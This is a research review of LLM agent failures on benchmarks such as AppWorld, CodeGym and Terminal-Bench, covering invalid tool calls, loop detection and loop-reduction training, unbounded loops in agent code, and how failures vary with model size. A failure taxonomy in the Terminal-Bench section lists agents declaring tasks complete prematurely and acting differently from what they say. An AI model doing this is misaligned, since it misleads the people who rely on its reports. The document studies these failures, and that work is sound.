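| Agents and tasks | What the study counted | Invalid calls |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B in AppWorld | Primary labels of 163 failed runs | 17.8% |
| τ-bench, Flash and Magentic-One | Critical failures in 125 runs | 0% |
| AgentRx's held-out runs | Critical failures in 45 runs | 2.2% |
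| Three small models on invoices | 200 inspected "not initialised" failures | 32% |
| GPT-4o and three other models on the Berkeley leaderboard | 356 errors | 0.3% |
| The same four models on NESTFUL | 252 errors | 45% |

The last two rows come from Huang, Fang and colleagues' counts and include non-existent tools and wrong argument names. Both rows cover the same models, so they show how much the errors depend on the tasks. On the Berkeley leaderboard, the models chose the wrong tool in 311 of the 356 errors. In NESTFUL, where the result of one call becomes an argument of the next, wrong argument names accounted for 77 of the 252 errors.

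The difference between 17.8% in AppWorld and 0% in AgentRx's three original groups of runs is too large to be due to chance. If invalid calls had caused even 2.4% of the failures in those groups, a sample of 125 would have included at least one such failure about 95% of the time.

Differences between the agents are part of the explanation. The τ-bench agent ran on GPT-4o and had its tools' specifications from the start. Qwen3-8B had to find the right documentation among hundreds of endpoints and, as McClendon and colleagues observed, often didn't open it. In Magentic-One, much of the work consists of agents instructing each other in ordinary language, which no schema covers. AgentRx's own results also vary by system. When Barke and colleagues ran their automatic method on the MAST trajectories, invalid calls were prominent in some of the multi-agent frameworks, although the judge's labels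 are not very reliable.

The labelling rules differ too. AgentRx's critical-step rule excludes malformed calls that the agent later fixes. It could also change the label of runs in which the agent never gets the call right. If an agent skips the documentation and then makes a call that the API rejects, an annotator could treat the skipped documentation as the critical failure and label it a failure to follow instructions, while GPT-4o might label the same run by the rejected call. Some of the 29 parameter failures in AppWorld could therefore get a different label under AgentRx's rule, even if the agent did exactly the same thing.

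Finally, agents differ in how often they recover. Suppose an agent makes *n* calls, each call has a chance *q* of being malformed, and the agent recovers from a malformed call with probability *r*. If the calls are independent, the chance that a malformed call ruins the run is

1 − (1 − *q*(1 − *r*))ⁿ

If an agent makes 15 calls, each with a 2% chance of being malformed, and repairs 85% of its malformed calls, the chance that at least one is never repaired is about 4%. If each call has a 10% chance of being malformed and the agent repairs only half of them, that chance is about 54%. These numbers are invented, although 85% is close to the recovery rate Xu and Wu measured for large commercial models that had left out a required field. A weaker agent is more likely to fail both because it makes more malformed calls and because it repairs a smaller share of them.

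The AgentRx dataset includes a category for every failure the annotators marked, so it could show whether the larger agents rarely make invalid calls or make them and then recover.

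## Repeating an action that did not work

An agent that can't repair a rejected call often sends it again. An agent may also repeat a call that worked, because it has lost the result or doesn't use it. How common repetition is depends heavily on what counts as a repeat. Training can remove most exact repeats, but for Qwen3-8B this mainly saves time and hardly raises the success rate.

### What counts as a loop

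In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues compare each step with every earlier step in the run. They write the step as a pair:

*x*ₜ = (κ(*a*ₜ), *o*ₜ)

*s*ₜ = 1 if *x*ₜ = *x*ᵢ for some *i* < *t*

*s*ₜ = 0 otherwise

Here *a*ₜ is the call, *o*ₜ is its result, and κ removes differences in spacing and argument order. A step with *s*ₜ = 1 is a looping action, and the loop rate is the share of runs with at least one looping action. A repeated call that returns something new doesn't count, because checking again can be sensible.

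Developers mostly want to stop a stuck agent before it wastes money, so their rules apply only after several repeats. The *agent stuck detector* in OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, can halt a run after four identical calls in a row with identical results, or after three that end in errors. The agent in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) gets a reminder after five identical calls in a row, and its run ends after eight if they keep failing. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a scaffold that checks the agent's 20 latest calls for matches and detects a loop within three repetitions, even if other calls come in between.

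*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counts cases where an agent makes the same call on three or more turns in a row, and found them in 12.4% of one model's runs. In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) look for a sequence of at least three actions that occurs twice in a run.

These rules can classify the same run differently. In this invented example, the user wants to reserve a library book, and the agent doesn't know that the reservation tool's argument is named `copy_id`.

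| Step | Call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `search(title="The Glass Orchard")` | Copy 88, on loan |
| 2 | `reserve(copy=88)` | Rejected: no argument `copy` |
| 3 | `reserve(book=88)` | Rejected: no argument `book` |
| 4 | `reserve(item=88)` | Rejected: no argument `item` |
| 5–8 | The same four calls in the same order | The same four results |
| 9 | `search(title="The Glass Orchard")` | Copy 88, available |
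| 10–12 | `reserve(item=88)`, three times | The same rejection each time |

| Rule | Steps it detects |
|---|---|
| Call and result both match any earlier step | 5–8 and 10–12 |
| Same call and result four times in a row | None |
| Same call with an error three times in a row | 10–12 |
| Same call five times in a row | None |
| Third matching call among the last 20 | 9, then 10–12 |
| A sequence of three or more actions that occurs twice | 1–8 |

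Step 9 is a false alarm. The agent searches for the third time, but the book has become available since the last search. A rule that ignores results flags this search just as it would a useless repeat.

OpenHands also compares the reasoning that comes with each call. If the agent gives a different reason each time it sends `reserve(item=88)`, the three calls don't count as the same.

An LLM judge labels a run by overall impression, without such a rule. Given the categories from the Qwen3-8B study, GPT-4o would probably label this run "wrong API parameters" because all nine reservation calls use a wrong argument name, but "repetition or loop" would be equally defensible.

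### Near-repeats

Steps 2 to 4 show a gap in all the exact rules. The agent is guessing argument names, and each guess differs from the last. If it had gone on to try `id`, `number` and `volume` instead of starting again, it could have used up its turns without a single action counting as looping. McClendon and colleagues describe this kind of guessing in their AppWorld runs.

Chen and colleagues tried broader definitions on Qwen3-8B's CodeGym runs. The last column gives the odds ratio of failure, for runs in which the agent has its full history, between those that contain the pattern and those that don't. A value above 1 means runs with the pattern fail more often.

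| Pattern | Share of actions, full history | Share of actions, summarised history | Odds ratio for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact repeat with the same result | 6.6% | 24.8% | 1.62 |
| Same tool, slightly different arguments or the same result | 46.7% | 34.3% | 0.68 |
| Arguments that switch from A to B and back | 0.4% | 0.3% | 3.10 |
| Different call, but a result already in the input | 21.1% | 22.5% | 0.69 |
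| Exact repeat with a new result | 8.9% | 10.7% | 2.00 |

Near-repeats make up almost half of all actions, and the runs that contain them fail less often. This makes sense in CodeGym, where an agent may have to search a grid cell by cell, making calls that look much alike. Chen and colleagues therefore count only exact repeats. That choice is harder to justify for AppWorld, where a series of rejected guesses is seldom useful. A better rule there might count consecutive rejections from the same endpoint, whatever the arguments.

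The last row is a reason to read all the odds ratios with caution. Repeats that return new information are associated with failure at least as strongly as repeats that return nothing new. They are very unlikely to be more harmful, so part of the association probably comes from long, difficult tasks, which give an agent more chances to repeat itself and more ways to fail.

### How summaries affect looping

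In one CodeGym run, Qwen3-8B had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It requested the next unvisited server three times, and each time the tool returned the one at row 3, column 0. The result couldn't change because the agent hadn't marked that server as visited. It marked the server later in the run, which allowed the search to continue.

Chen and colleagues measured how often an agent repeats an action that did not work, using 300 tasks with at most 30 turns each. The loop rate was 29.0% when the agent had its full history. It rose to 51.0% when the scaffold summarised the history at 8,192 tokens, 57.3% at 4,096 tokens and 64.7% at 2,048 tokens.

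Three Gemini models also looped more with summaries. On tasks long enough to trigger a summary, Gemini 3.1 Pro's loop rate rose from 33.1% to 61.9% and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's from 40.8% to 47.1%. Llama 3.1 8B is an exception that gets little attention in the paper. It looped in 44.0% of runs with its full history and 43.7% with summaries, so its loops must have some other cause.

To see why summaries matter for Qwen3-8B, Chen and colleagues stopped the agent at 300 points after a compression. At each point, they sampled its next action eight times with its latest call and result in the input, and eight times with both deleted. The agent repeated the call in 3.3% of samples when the call and result were in the input and in 48.8% when they weren't. So the model does use this information to avoid repeating calls.

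The wording of the record matters much less than whether the record is there. At 150 points where the agent had looped, it repeated the call in 15.3% of samples with the original text, 17.6% with a one-line statement of the call and its result, and 43.3% with the record deleted. In a similar test, a note saying only that the agent had proposed the call did not help, and the agent made the call in 73.9% of samples, about as often as before it had ever run it.

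Including a list of past calls in the summary did not stop the agent from looping. The loop rate was 62.7% with a ledger of tried actions and 52.0% with a trace of every executed call. The ledger may have been incomplete, since Qwen3-8B wrote its own summaries, or the agent may have overlooked the right entry in a long list.

Missing records also can't explain all the loops. In 25.2% of the runs with summaries, the agent repeated a call that was still in its input word for word. In another 32.1%, it repeated only calls that the scaffold had already summarised, which brings the total share of runs with repeated calls to 57.3%.

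The 3.3% from the deletion test is the chance of one particular repeat at one step, so it is consistent with the 25.2%. An agent with a 3.3% chance of looping at each step would loop at least once in about 28% of ten-step runs. The risk also grows as the run goes on. With the full history, looping actions made up 2.3% of the first five steps and 13.9% of steps 16 to 20.

### Training an agent on its own loops

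Chen and colleagues use these repeats as training data. When the agent loops at step *t* and later does something else, they build a pair of actions for the same input:

*x* = the history before step *t*

*y*⁻ = the looping action *a*ₜ

*y*⁺ = the first later action that is a different call and not itself a looping action

In the server example, *y*⁻ is the repeated search and *y*⁺ is the call that marks the server as visited. A program can find such pairs without knowing the right answer to the task or whether the run succeeded. Of the 8,000 pairs for Qwen3-8B, 82.6% came from failed runs. If the agent never leaves the loop, there is no *y*⁺, so there is no pair.

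The training method is direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a model to prefer one response over another. It minimises

*L* = −log σ(β log[π_θ(*y*⁺|*x*) / π_ref(*y*⁺|*x*)] − β log[π_θ(*y*⁻|*x*) / π_ref(*y*⁻|*x*)])

where π_θ is the model in training, π_ref is a fixed copy of the original, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant β, here 0.05, scales the comparison. The loss falls when *y*⁺ gains probability relative to *y*⁻, compared with the original model.

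The loss can fall even if both actions become less likely, as long as the log-probability of the looping action falls further. During training, the average log-probability of the looping action fell from −40.6 to −132.6 and that of the alternative fell from −44.0 to −51.1, so the model mostly learned what to avoid.

The alternative still matters. With the proper pairs, the loop rate fell to about 6%. It fell only to 36.1% when Chen and colleagues replaced each *y*⁺ with one from another pair, and to 37.7% when they trained the model to imitate *y*⁺ without the contrast.

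The next table compares each model before and after training, with summaries at 4,096 tokens throughout. The pairs came from each model's own runs.

| Model | Loop rate | Task success | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 25.1% → 25.9% | 15.0 → 4.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.7% → 2.0% | 17.8% → 19.4% | 17.5 → 5.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.7% → 26.0% | 49.7% → 55.3% | 19.2 → 15.0 |
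| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 45.1% → 52.3% | 15.3 → 8.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 37.7% → 44.8% | 13.5 → 8.8 |

Qwen3-8B gained 0.8 points, or about two tasks in 300. The 14B and 32B models each gained about 7 points, or 21 tasks, and recovered most of what they had lost when the scaffold began summarising their history. The trained 14B model was evaluated only once, so its gain is less certain than the 32B model's.

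Size does not fully explain the results, because Qwen3.5-9B gained 5.6 points. It was also the most successful model before training, which suggests that initial ability may matter. An agent that stops repeating a failed action still needs to find a better one, and a weak model may not be able to.

Chen and colleagues' own tests support this. They took 250 points where Qwen3-8B had looped and had the trained and untrained versions each choose one action. Training cut repeats from 15.6% to 6.0%, but the trained version chose the recorded way out of the loop no more often than the untrained one (19.2%, compared with 20.8%). The share of points at which it submitted a final answer rose from 3.6% to 24.0%.

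So the trained agent often stops searching and answers, with surprisingly little loss of accuracy. On 164 of the 300 tasks, it answered within four steps on average and was right in 30.1% of runs. The untrained agent was right equally often on those tasks but took an average of 13 steps.

Early answers also lower the loop rate because shorter runs have fewer chances to loop. But they don't explain the whole drop. Among runs that reached steps 6 to 10, the share of actions in those steps that were loops fell from 22.3% to 4.1%.

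### Whether loops cause failure

Chen and colleagues compared looping and loop-free runs for six models, and the looping runs failed more often in all six. With summaries, Qwen3-8B failed 85% of its looping runs and 68% of its loop-free runs. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 48% and 12%.

Loops can cause failure by using up turns, and Qwen3-8B's looping runs contained 6.5 looping actions on average. But an agent may also loop because the task is too hard for it, in which case it would have failed anyway. For Terminal-Bench, Zhao and colleagues treat repetition mainly as something agents do once a run is lost.

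The training results allow a rough test of whether loops cause failures. If loops caused the whole difference in failure rates between runs with and without them, reducing loops should raise the success rate by that difference multiplied by the fall in the loop rate.

| Model | Fall in loop rate | Difference in failure rate | Expected gain | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 51.2 points | 17.2 points | 8.8 points | 0.8 points |
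| Qwen3-14B | 30.6 points | 23.1 points | 7.1 points | 7.2 points |

The close match for the 14B model is partly luck, because the failure rates come from other CodeGym tasks and training also changed the point at which the agents stopped. Still, the contrast suggests that loops mostly accompany failure in Qwen3-8B, while in the 14B model they may prevent some successes.

Chen and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen3-8B only on pairs from environments other than CodeGym. Its success rate on CodeGym rose from 25.1% to 31.3%, even though it still looped in 55.3% of runs, almost as often as the untrained model.

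The researchers also tried a blocker, a program that refuses any repeated call and returns the earlier result with a warning. Executed loops fell to 5.7% of runs, but the success rate was 25.3%. The agent still requested calls it had already made in 71.3% of runs with the blocker, compared with 69.8% without it. This result shows that stopping the calls from running is a poor fix, but it doesn't show that loops are harmless, because each refused request still used up a turn.

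Zenkri and Brock's evidence looks more favourable to the causal view. Their agent had to open a lockbox, a puzzle with four moving parts that block one another in ways the agent has to discover. In a simulation, they sometimes told GPT-4o the opposite of what its action had done. Success rose from 23.3% with accurate reports to about 66% when 40% of the reports were false, then fell as the share of false reports increased further. Loops were also least common when 40% of the reports were false, and looping was negatively correlated with success across the trials (*r* = −0.69).

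Their explanation is that an agent that keeps getting the same accurate report keeps making the same move, and a false report breaks the pattern. This is plausible, but fewer loops can't account for the whole improvement. The share of trials with a loop started at about 80% and fell by at most 26 percentage points. Even if every avoided loop had turned a failure into a success, the success rate would have risen by at most 26 points, but it rose by about 43. The noise must also have helped in some other way, perhaps by shortening the remaining loops.

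Each noise level had only 30 trials. Zenkri and Brock's rule is based only on actions, so it can count a sequence as a loop even when the agent repeats it for a good reason, with the parts in new positions.

### Two figures for the same model on AppWorld

Chen and colleagues found repetition in 73.7% of Qwen3-8B's AppWorld runs. In McClendon and colleagues' study, GPT-4o assigned repetition as the primary label to only three of 163 failures (1.8%). Both figures can be right because a run that contains a loop can get a different primary label.

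If 73.7% of McClendon and colleagues' 168 runs also contained a repeated action, that would be about 124 runs. Only five of the 168 runs succeeded, so at least 119 of those 124 would have failed. GPT-4o could have detected the repetition in all 119 and still given 116 of them another primary label, such as one for the rejected parameter the agent kept sending or the login it kept trying to restore.

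The set-ups differ as well, so the true overlap may be smaller:

- **Context.** The 4-bit model behind McClendon and colleagues' counts had a window of 32,768 tokens and no summaries. Chen and colleagues normally summarise at 4,096 tokens, which makes Qwen3-8B loop more.
- **Detector.** In AppWorld, Chen and colleagues used a detector specific to that environment, so the 73.7% may not follow their CodeGym rule exactly.
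- **Actions.** McClendon and colleagues' agent writes blocks of Python that can contain several calls. A rule that compares whole blocks would miss a repeated call inside a new block, and a rule that compares single calls would find it.

A rule that counts a loop only when a repeated action returns the same result might miss even the repeated logins that McClendon and colleagues describe. Reading the password list twice returns the same passwords, so it counts as a loop, but a second login may return a new access token.

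Someone could settle much of this by running one detector over McClendon and colleagues' saved trajectories.

Results on AppWorld also give little reason to think that loops hold Qwen3-8B back. After training on pairs from CodeGym and three other sources, the model's loop rate fell from 73.7% to 40.9%, but its success rate also fell, from 7.0% to 5.8%.

### Agents placed inside an existing loop

A model's loop rate depends on both how well it avoids loops and how well it escapes them. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could escape by giving them a history that already contained a loop.

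The researchers ran GPT-4o mini, Qwen2.5-72B and other models on WebArena, a set of simulated websites, and used a script to find repeated actions. They checked by hand that the agent, not the website, was at fault. Then they saved the model's complete input at the third repetition, and in some cases at the sixth, and used it to prompt other models for the next action.

In one of these histories, the agent is looking for an order from April 2023 and has clicked the same nonexistent link three times. The agent's stated reason is first to go to page 2, then to go back to page 1, then to go to page 2 again. OpenHands' detector compares reasons as well as actions, so it might not treat these clicks as identical.

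Another model, o4-mini, scored each response. An agent got 0 if it repeated the action again, 1 if it did something else without mentioning the repetition, and 2 if it recognised the repetition and changed course. Zhang and colleagues keep the middle score separate because an agent that changes course without comment may have done so by chance.

| Model | Continued the loop |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.7% |
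| Qwen2.5-72B | 31.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 33.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 43.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% |

The 7-billion-parameter model did about as well as GPT-4o and much better than a Llama model ten times its size. All of these models are now old, but within this group, size doesn't predict which models stop repeating a failed action.

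The test covers only one step, so a model that leaves the loop may go straight back into it. The test also doesn't measure how often models enter such loops in their own runs. Some of the larger models might rarely do so.

The judge, o4-mini, adds some error. It agreed with human scores 76% of the time across a sample from all of MIRAGE-Bench's tests. For the figures in the table, a string comparison could have replaced most of the judging, because it can check whether the next action is the same as the last. A judge is needed only to decide whether the agent recognised the problem.

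### Loops in the agent's program

Repetition can come from the program around the model as well as from the model's own choices. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines an infinite agentic loop as a path in the code that keeps triggering model calls, tool calls or other costly steps with no effective limit.

One of their examples comes from Bisheng, an open-source project. Its code for calling models from the company Moonshot works like this:

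1. The program sends the conversation to the model.
2. If the model asks for a web search, the program adds the request and a reply to the conversation.
3. If the model's response ended in a tool request, the program returns to step 1.

The program runs until the model stops calling tools, with no limit on the number of rounds, and the conversation gets longer and more expensive each time. If the model calls a tool other than web search, a `break` statement exits only the inner loop over tool calls. The outer loop then sends the model the same conversation again.

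Most agent frameworks let developers limit the number of turns, but Hou and colleagues point out that developers leave the limit out, switch it off, or put it where it doesn't cover the path that repeats. To find such cases, the researchers built a program that analyzes source code without running it. It traces how the output of a model or tool can lead to another call, and checks whether a limit covers the whole path.

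A tool scanned 6,549 agent projects and reported 74 possible unbounded loops. Manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects, which is fewer than 1% of those scanned. The tool is therefore usually right when it reports a loop, but these results don't show how many loops it misses.

The scan deliberately leaves out agents that make no progress for reasons that aren't visible in the code, so it excludes most of the loops in CodeGym and AppWorld. Those agents run under a turn limit, so their programs always stop, however often the model repeats itself. An unbounded program may never repeat an action. It could run a new search each time and get a new result, and an exact-match detector would not flag it.

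The two problems also need different repairs. A turn limit would keep the Bisheng loop from running too long, but it wouldn't help Qwen3-8B find the right argument name. A trajectory won't always show which problem occurred. The Bisheng loop sits inside the code that calls the model, so a log kept by the surrounding agent might record dozens of model calls as one very slow reply. An annotator would need the log of requests to the model provider to see the loop.

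## Whether small models fail differently from large ones

Two studies from 2026 disagree about whether small models fail differently from large ones. McClendon and colleagues argue that small models fail largely on "mechanical" matters such as logins, schemas and context, while frontier models (the most capable ones available) fail mainly on complex reasoning. Suvarna and colleagues argue that small and large models share their main failure modes, but small models fail in these ways more often. The claims conflict less than they seem to, because the first describes the mix of a model's failures and the second describes how common each failure is. Most of the evidence fits Suvarna and colleagues' view, although malformed actions seem to increase faster than other errors as models get weaker.

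McClendon and colleagues labelled only runs by Qwen3-8B, a small model, so their statement about how frontier models fail is an assumption, though a common one.

### The same labels for two 9B models and GLM-5.2

Suvarna and colleagues compared Qwen3.5-9B, Tmax-9B and GLM-5.2. Tmax-9B is a version of Qwen3.5-9B that other researchers trained further for terminal work, and GLM-5.2 is an open model with 744 billion parameters. The agents worked on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and on TBLite, a set of 100 command-line tasks that are easier for small models. GPT-5 then labeled a sample of the failed TBLite runs, judging each category separately, so one run could have several labels. The first eight categories come from a taxonomy that Mike Merrill and colleagues built for Terminal-Bench, and Suvarna's team added the last with small models in mind.

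| Failure mode | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Disobeyed specification | Contradicts an explicit requirement or prohibition in the task |
| Step repetition | Redoes something it has already tried, although nothing relevant has changed |
| Unaware of termination | Carries on after it has succeeded or clearly cannot succeed |
| Context loss | Forgets or contradicts something recent, such as a file it made or an error it saw |
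| Premature termination | Declares the task complete before meeting its stated objectives |
| No or irrelevant verification | Finishes without any useful check |
| Weak verification | Checks its work, but not the properties that matter |
| Reasoning–action mismatch | Does something different from what it says it is doing |
| Context-overflow looping | Reaches the context limit, then proposes a failed approach as if it were new |

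Step repetition, disobeyed specifications and weak verification were among the most common failure modes for all three models. Both 9B models had each of these failures in a larger share of their failed runs than GLM-5.2 did. Being unaware of termination was about equally common in all three. The added category applied to at most 2.8% of failed runs in the main scaffold.

These shares cover different tasks for each model, because GLM-5.2 fails mostly on hard tasks and the 9B models also fail on easier ones. If hard tasks make agents repeat themselves or check their work badly, GLM-5.2's failed runs should have shown these problems more often than the 9B models' did. They showed them less often, which strengthens the result. But the comparison includes only one large model, and Suvarna and colleagues don't report any human check of GPT-5's labels.

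### What repeated attempts add to a label

Because the labels were so similar, Suvarna and colleagues looked for other differences between the models. They ran each model 32 times on every task and estimated its chance of solving the task at least once in *k* attempts. If *c* of *n* attempts succeeded, the estimate is

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. For *k* = 1 this is the ordinary success rate. For *k* = 32 it is 1 if the model ever solved the task and 0 if it never did.

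The researchers also tested whether the models could recognise a successful run. Each model read 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at the same task, without the agent's private reasoning, and scored each from 0 to 1. The attempt it scored highest was its pick. Each model also estimated its chance of success from the task description before it started. Overconfidence is the average estimate minus the actual success rate.

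| Result on TBLite | Qwen3.5-9B | Tmax-9B | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in one attempt | 42.0% | 55.1% | 72.8% |
| At least one success in 32 | 85.0% | 84.0% | 92.0% |
| Success of the picked attempt | 54.2% | 55.4% | 64.6% |
| Overconfidence (points) | 38 | 22 | 13 |

Suvarna and colleagues conclude that repeated attempts narrow the gap between Tmax-9B and GLM-5.2, which falls from 17.7 percentage points with one attempt to 8.0 with 32. But GLM-5.2 had less room to improve, and the ratio of their unsolved tasks rose. Tmax-9B left 1.65 times as many tasks unsolved as GLM-5.2 after one attempt and twice as many after 32 (16 against 8). On the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, Tmax-9B needed 32 attempts to reach 61.8%, about what GLM-5.2 achieved in one (62.3%).

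The extra training that produced Tmax-9B raised its single-attempt success on TBLite by 13 points but didn't increase the number of tasks it could ever solve. The training mostly made the model more reliable at tasks it could already solve.

In the same figures, most of each model's failures were on tasks it solved at least once. Qwen3.5-9B failed 58% of its attempts. Tasks it never solved account for 15 of those 58 percentage points, so about three quarters of its failures were on tasks it sometimes solved. The share is 64% for Tmax-9B and 71% for GLM-5.2. By this measure, too, the small models fail more often than the large one but in much the same way.

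A failure label describes one run, so it can't show whether the agent could solve the task on another attempt. An annotator could label a run "step repetition" whether the task is beyond the agent's ability or the agent would solve it on its next try. More attempts would help only in the second case, and only if there is a way to tell which attempt worked.

Small models are poor at picking a successful attempt out of several. Picking at random from Qwen3.5-9B's attempts would succeed 42.0% of the time, and a perfect picker would succeed 85.0% of the time. GLM-5.2 closed 53% of the gap between those two rates, Tmax-9B 31% and Qwen3.5-9B 28%. On the Terminal-Bench task where Qwen3.5-9B had marked 31 of its 32 attempts as successes, GLM-5.2 picked the one that had passed. GLM-5.2 was also the best picker when the attempts came from the other two models. Its lead over the better small model ranged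 from 5 to 49 points, depending on the benchmark and on which model had made the attempts.

This makes the label "weak verification" more informative. An agent can get it by running the wrong test or by misreading good evidence. The picking experiment isolates misreading, because the models could read the log but not run anything. Small models evidently have trouble interpreting evidence even when they are shown a successful attempt, so prompting them to run more tests may not be enough.

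The confidence results are less clear. Adding each model's overconfidence to its success rate gives its average estimate of its own chance of success, which was about 80% for Qwen3.5-9B, 77% for Tmax-9B and 86% for GLM-5.2. These estimates are similar, so most of the difference in overconfidence comes from how often the models succeeded. For example, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both estimated an 88% chance of success on a task called `token-auth-websocket`, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

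Suvarna and colleagues also report Brier scores, the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower scores are better, and GLM-5.2 scored 0.21 against about 0.30 for Tmax-9B. A model that gave its average success rate *r* as the estimate for every task would score *r*(1 − *r*), which is 0.20 for GLM-5.2 and 0.25 for Tmax-9B. So around half of the gap between the two models arises because outcomes are harder to predict when the success rate is near 50%.

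### Why shares of failures are not comparable

Suppose a large and a small model try the same 100 tasks, and each failed run gets one primary label. The numbers are invented.

| Primary label | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | 4 | 32 |
| Schema violation | 4 | 24 |
| Planning | 12 | 24 |
| All failures | 20 | 80 |

The small model made twice as many planning failures as the large model on the same tasks, even though planning caused only 30% of its failures, compared with 60% of the large model's. A reader who saw only these percentages would be misled into concluding that large models fail on reasoning and small ones on mechanical matters.

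Even that comparison flatters the small model, because a run that ends at a login never gets far enough to fail at planning. The answer depends on what the 12 and 24 planning failures are divided by:

| Planning failures as a share of | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| All failures | 60% | 30% |
| All tasks | 12% | 24% |
| Runs without a credential or schema failure | 13% | 55% |

The values in the last row are 12/92 and 24/44. The calculation assumes that the agent deals with logins and schemas before its planning matters, which is only roughly true of real runs. Because shares of failures add up to 100%, fixing the small model's logins would also raise its share of planning failures, even if its planning stayed the same.

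In McClendon and colleagues' study, GPT-4o attributed 43 of Qwen3-8B's failures to planning, or 26% of the 168 tasks. When Min and colleagues tested MiniMax-M3, a much more capable model, on the same tasks with its full history, it failed only about 24 for any reason. Even if all of those were planning errors, Qwen3-8B made more. Planning errors may well make up a larger share of the large model's failures, but small models don't make fewer reasoning errors.

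*Beyond Fluent Generation* (2026), which tested models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, reports an extreme case in which every failure was of one kind. When Qwen2.5-1.5B always output its most probable next token, the test's program could not recover valid JSON from any of the failed outputs. The model could still usually write a valid tool call, since it failed only 25 of 100 prompts. Twenty of those failures involved the weather tool, and it made no errors with three of the other four tools. The program stopped at the first error it found, so a malformed call could also have had a wrong tool or a wrong value that was not recorded.

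Researchers can avoid some of these problems by putting every model in the same situation. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) gives small models of different sizes identical histories ending in a failed call and measures how likely each is to repeat the call. The tendency changes steadily with size, but the study doesn't cover frontier models, and its failed calls are artificial. *Fara-1.5* (2026) trains agents of three sizes to operate a computer and compares their successful runs only on tasks that all three sizes solved. These runs have very similar lengths. Failed runs cluster near the 100-step limit at every size, most strongly for the smaller models.

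### Larger models on other tasks

If size determined how agents fail, larger models of different sizes should also fail differently. For *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, Roig (2025) read 900 runs by hand, 30 for each of three models in each of ten scenarios. The models were Granite 4 Small (32 billion parameters), Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion) and DeepSeek V3.1 (671 billion). The agents had to create files, extract lines from long texts, and analyse spreadsheets and databases, and each run was limited to 20 turns.

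Roig found four recurring patterns across the models:

- The agent acts before looking, for example by guessing a database's structure.
- It replaces something missing with a plausible alternative.
- Irrelevant data distracts it.
- Its execution breaks down under load, with malformed calls or endless repetition.

Execution problems would count as mechanical in McClendon and colleagues' terms, yet Roig found them in models of 32 billion parameters and more.

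Roig concludes that size alone doesn't predict how robust an agent is. In some scenarios, Llama 4 Maverick was only slightly better than Granite 4 Small, which has less than a tenth of its parameters. DeepSeek V3.1 also scored higher than DeepSeek V3, which has the same architecture and size but different training after the initial stage. The DeepSeek comparison is better evidence because it holds size constant. The three main models do rank in order of size on the full benchmark, but Roig picked them to represent different levels of performance, so their ranking alone is weak evidence about the effect of size. None of the three is small enough to run on an ordinary personal computer.

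*IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) uses MAST's 14 failure modes to label 310 IT-operations runs, in which agents investigated faults in computer systems. They show how the number of problems per run can vary. Recall is roughly the share of the correct causes that the agent named.

| Model | Runs | Average recall | Failure modes per failed run |
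|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 75.5% | 2.6 |
| Kimi K2 | 105 | 28.6% | 4.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 105 | 12.4% | 5.3 |

Weaker models had more problems per failed run. Sebin and colleagues describe Gemini's failures as isolated and GPT-OSS-120B's as cascading, with a small reasoning error leading to others. This resembles Suvarna and colleagues' result, but model size doesn't explain the difference. Kimi K2, with about a trillion parameters, is many times larger than GPT-OSS-120B but had nearly as many problems per failed run.

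Some failure modes differed more between models than others. GPT-OSS-120B lost part of the conversation history in 24% of its runs, Kimi K2 in 7% and Gemini in none. Repetition appeared in more than 90% of Kimi K2's *successful* runs. Checking a repair in these tasks often means querying the same measurement again, so frequent repetition in failed runs would be weak evidence that it caused the failures.

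In *GuardianAgentBench*, Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that models fail differently as they improve. They tested six large models on 580 scenarios and found that stronger models mostly leave out required tool calls, while weaker ones more often repeat calls or choose the wrong tool. Missing calls made up about 57% of GPT-5.2 Pro's failures, compared with 36% to 39% of DeepSeek-V3.2's.

The paper's table doesn't quite fit this explanation. GPT-OSS-120B was one of the two weakest models, but missing calls made up about 55% of its failures, and its distribution over all five categories is almost the same as GPT-5.2 Pro's. Both models come from OpenAI, so similar training may matter more here than overall strength. Claude Opus 4.5, the most successful model, had a lower share of missing calls (46% to 48%) than either.

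### From failure labels to missing skills

Two models can also get the same failure label even though they lack different skills. *TRACE* (Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) analysed around 10,000 trajectories from four benchmarks, including τ²-bench and the Berkeley leaderboard. The trajectories came from Qwen3 at 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and from four larger models, including GPT-5.4 Mini and Kimi K2.5. Its taxonomy groups failures by whether they occur in choosing and planning actions, monitoring progress, or evaluating the outcome. It links each type of failure to skills such as state tracking, self-correction and following policies.

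They found that some failure patterns recur across both benchmarks and model families, which again suggests shared failure modes. But identifying the skill behind a failure requires interpretation. An agent that books the wrong flight may have lost track of the state or misunderstood the policy.

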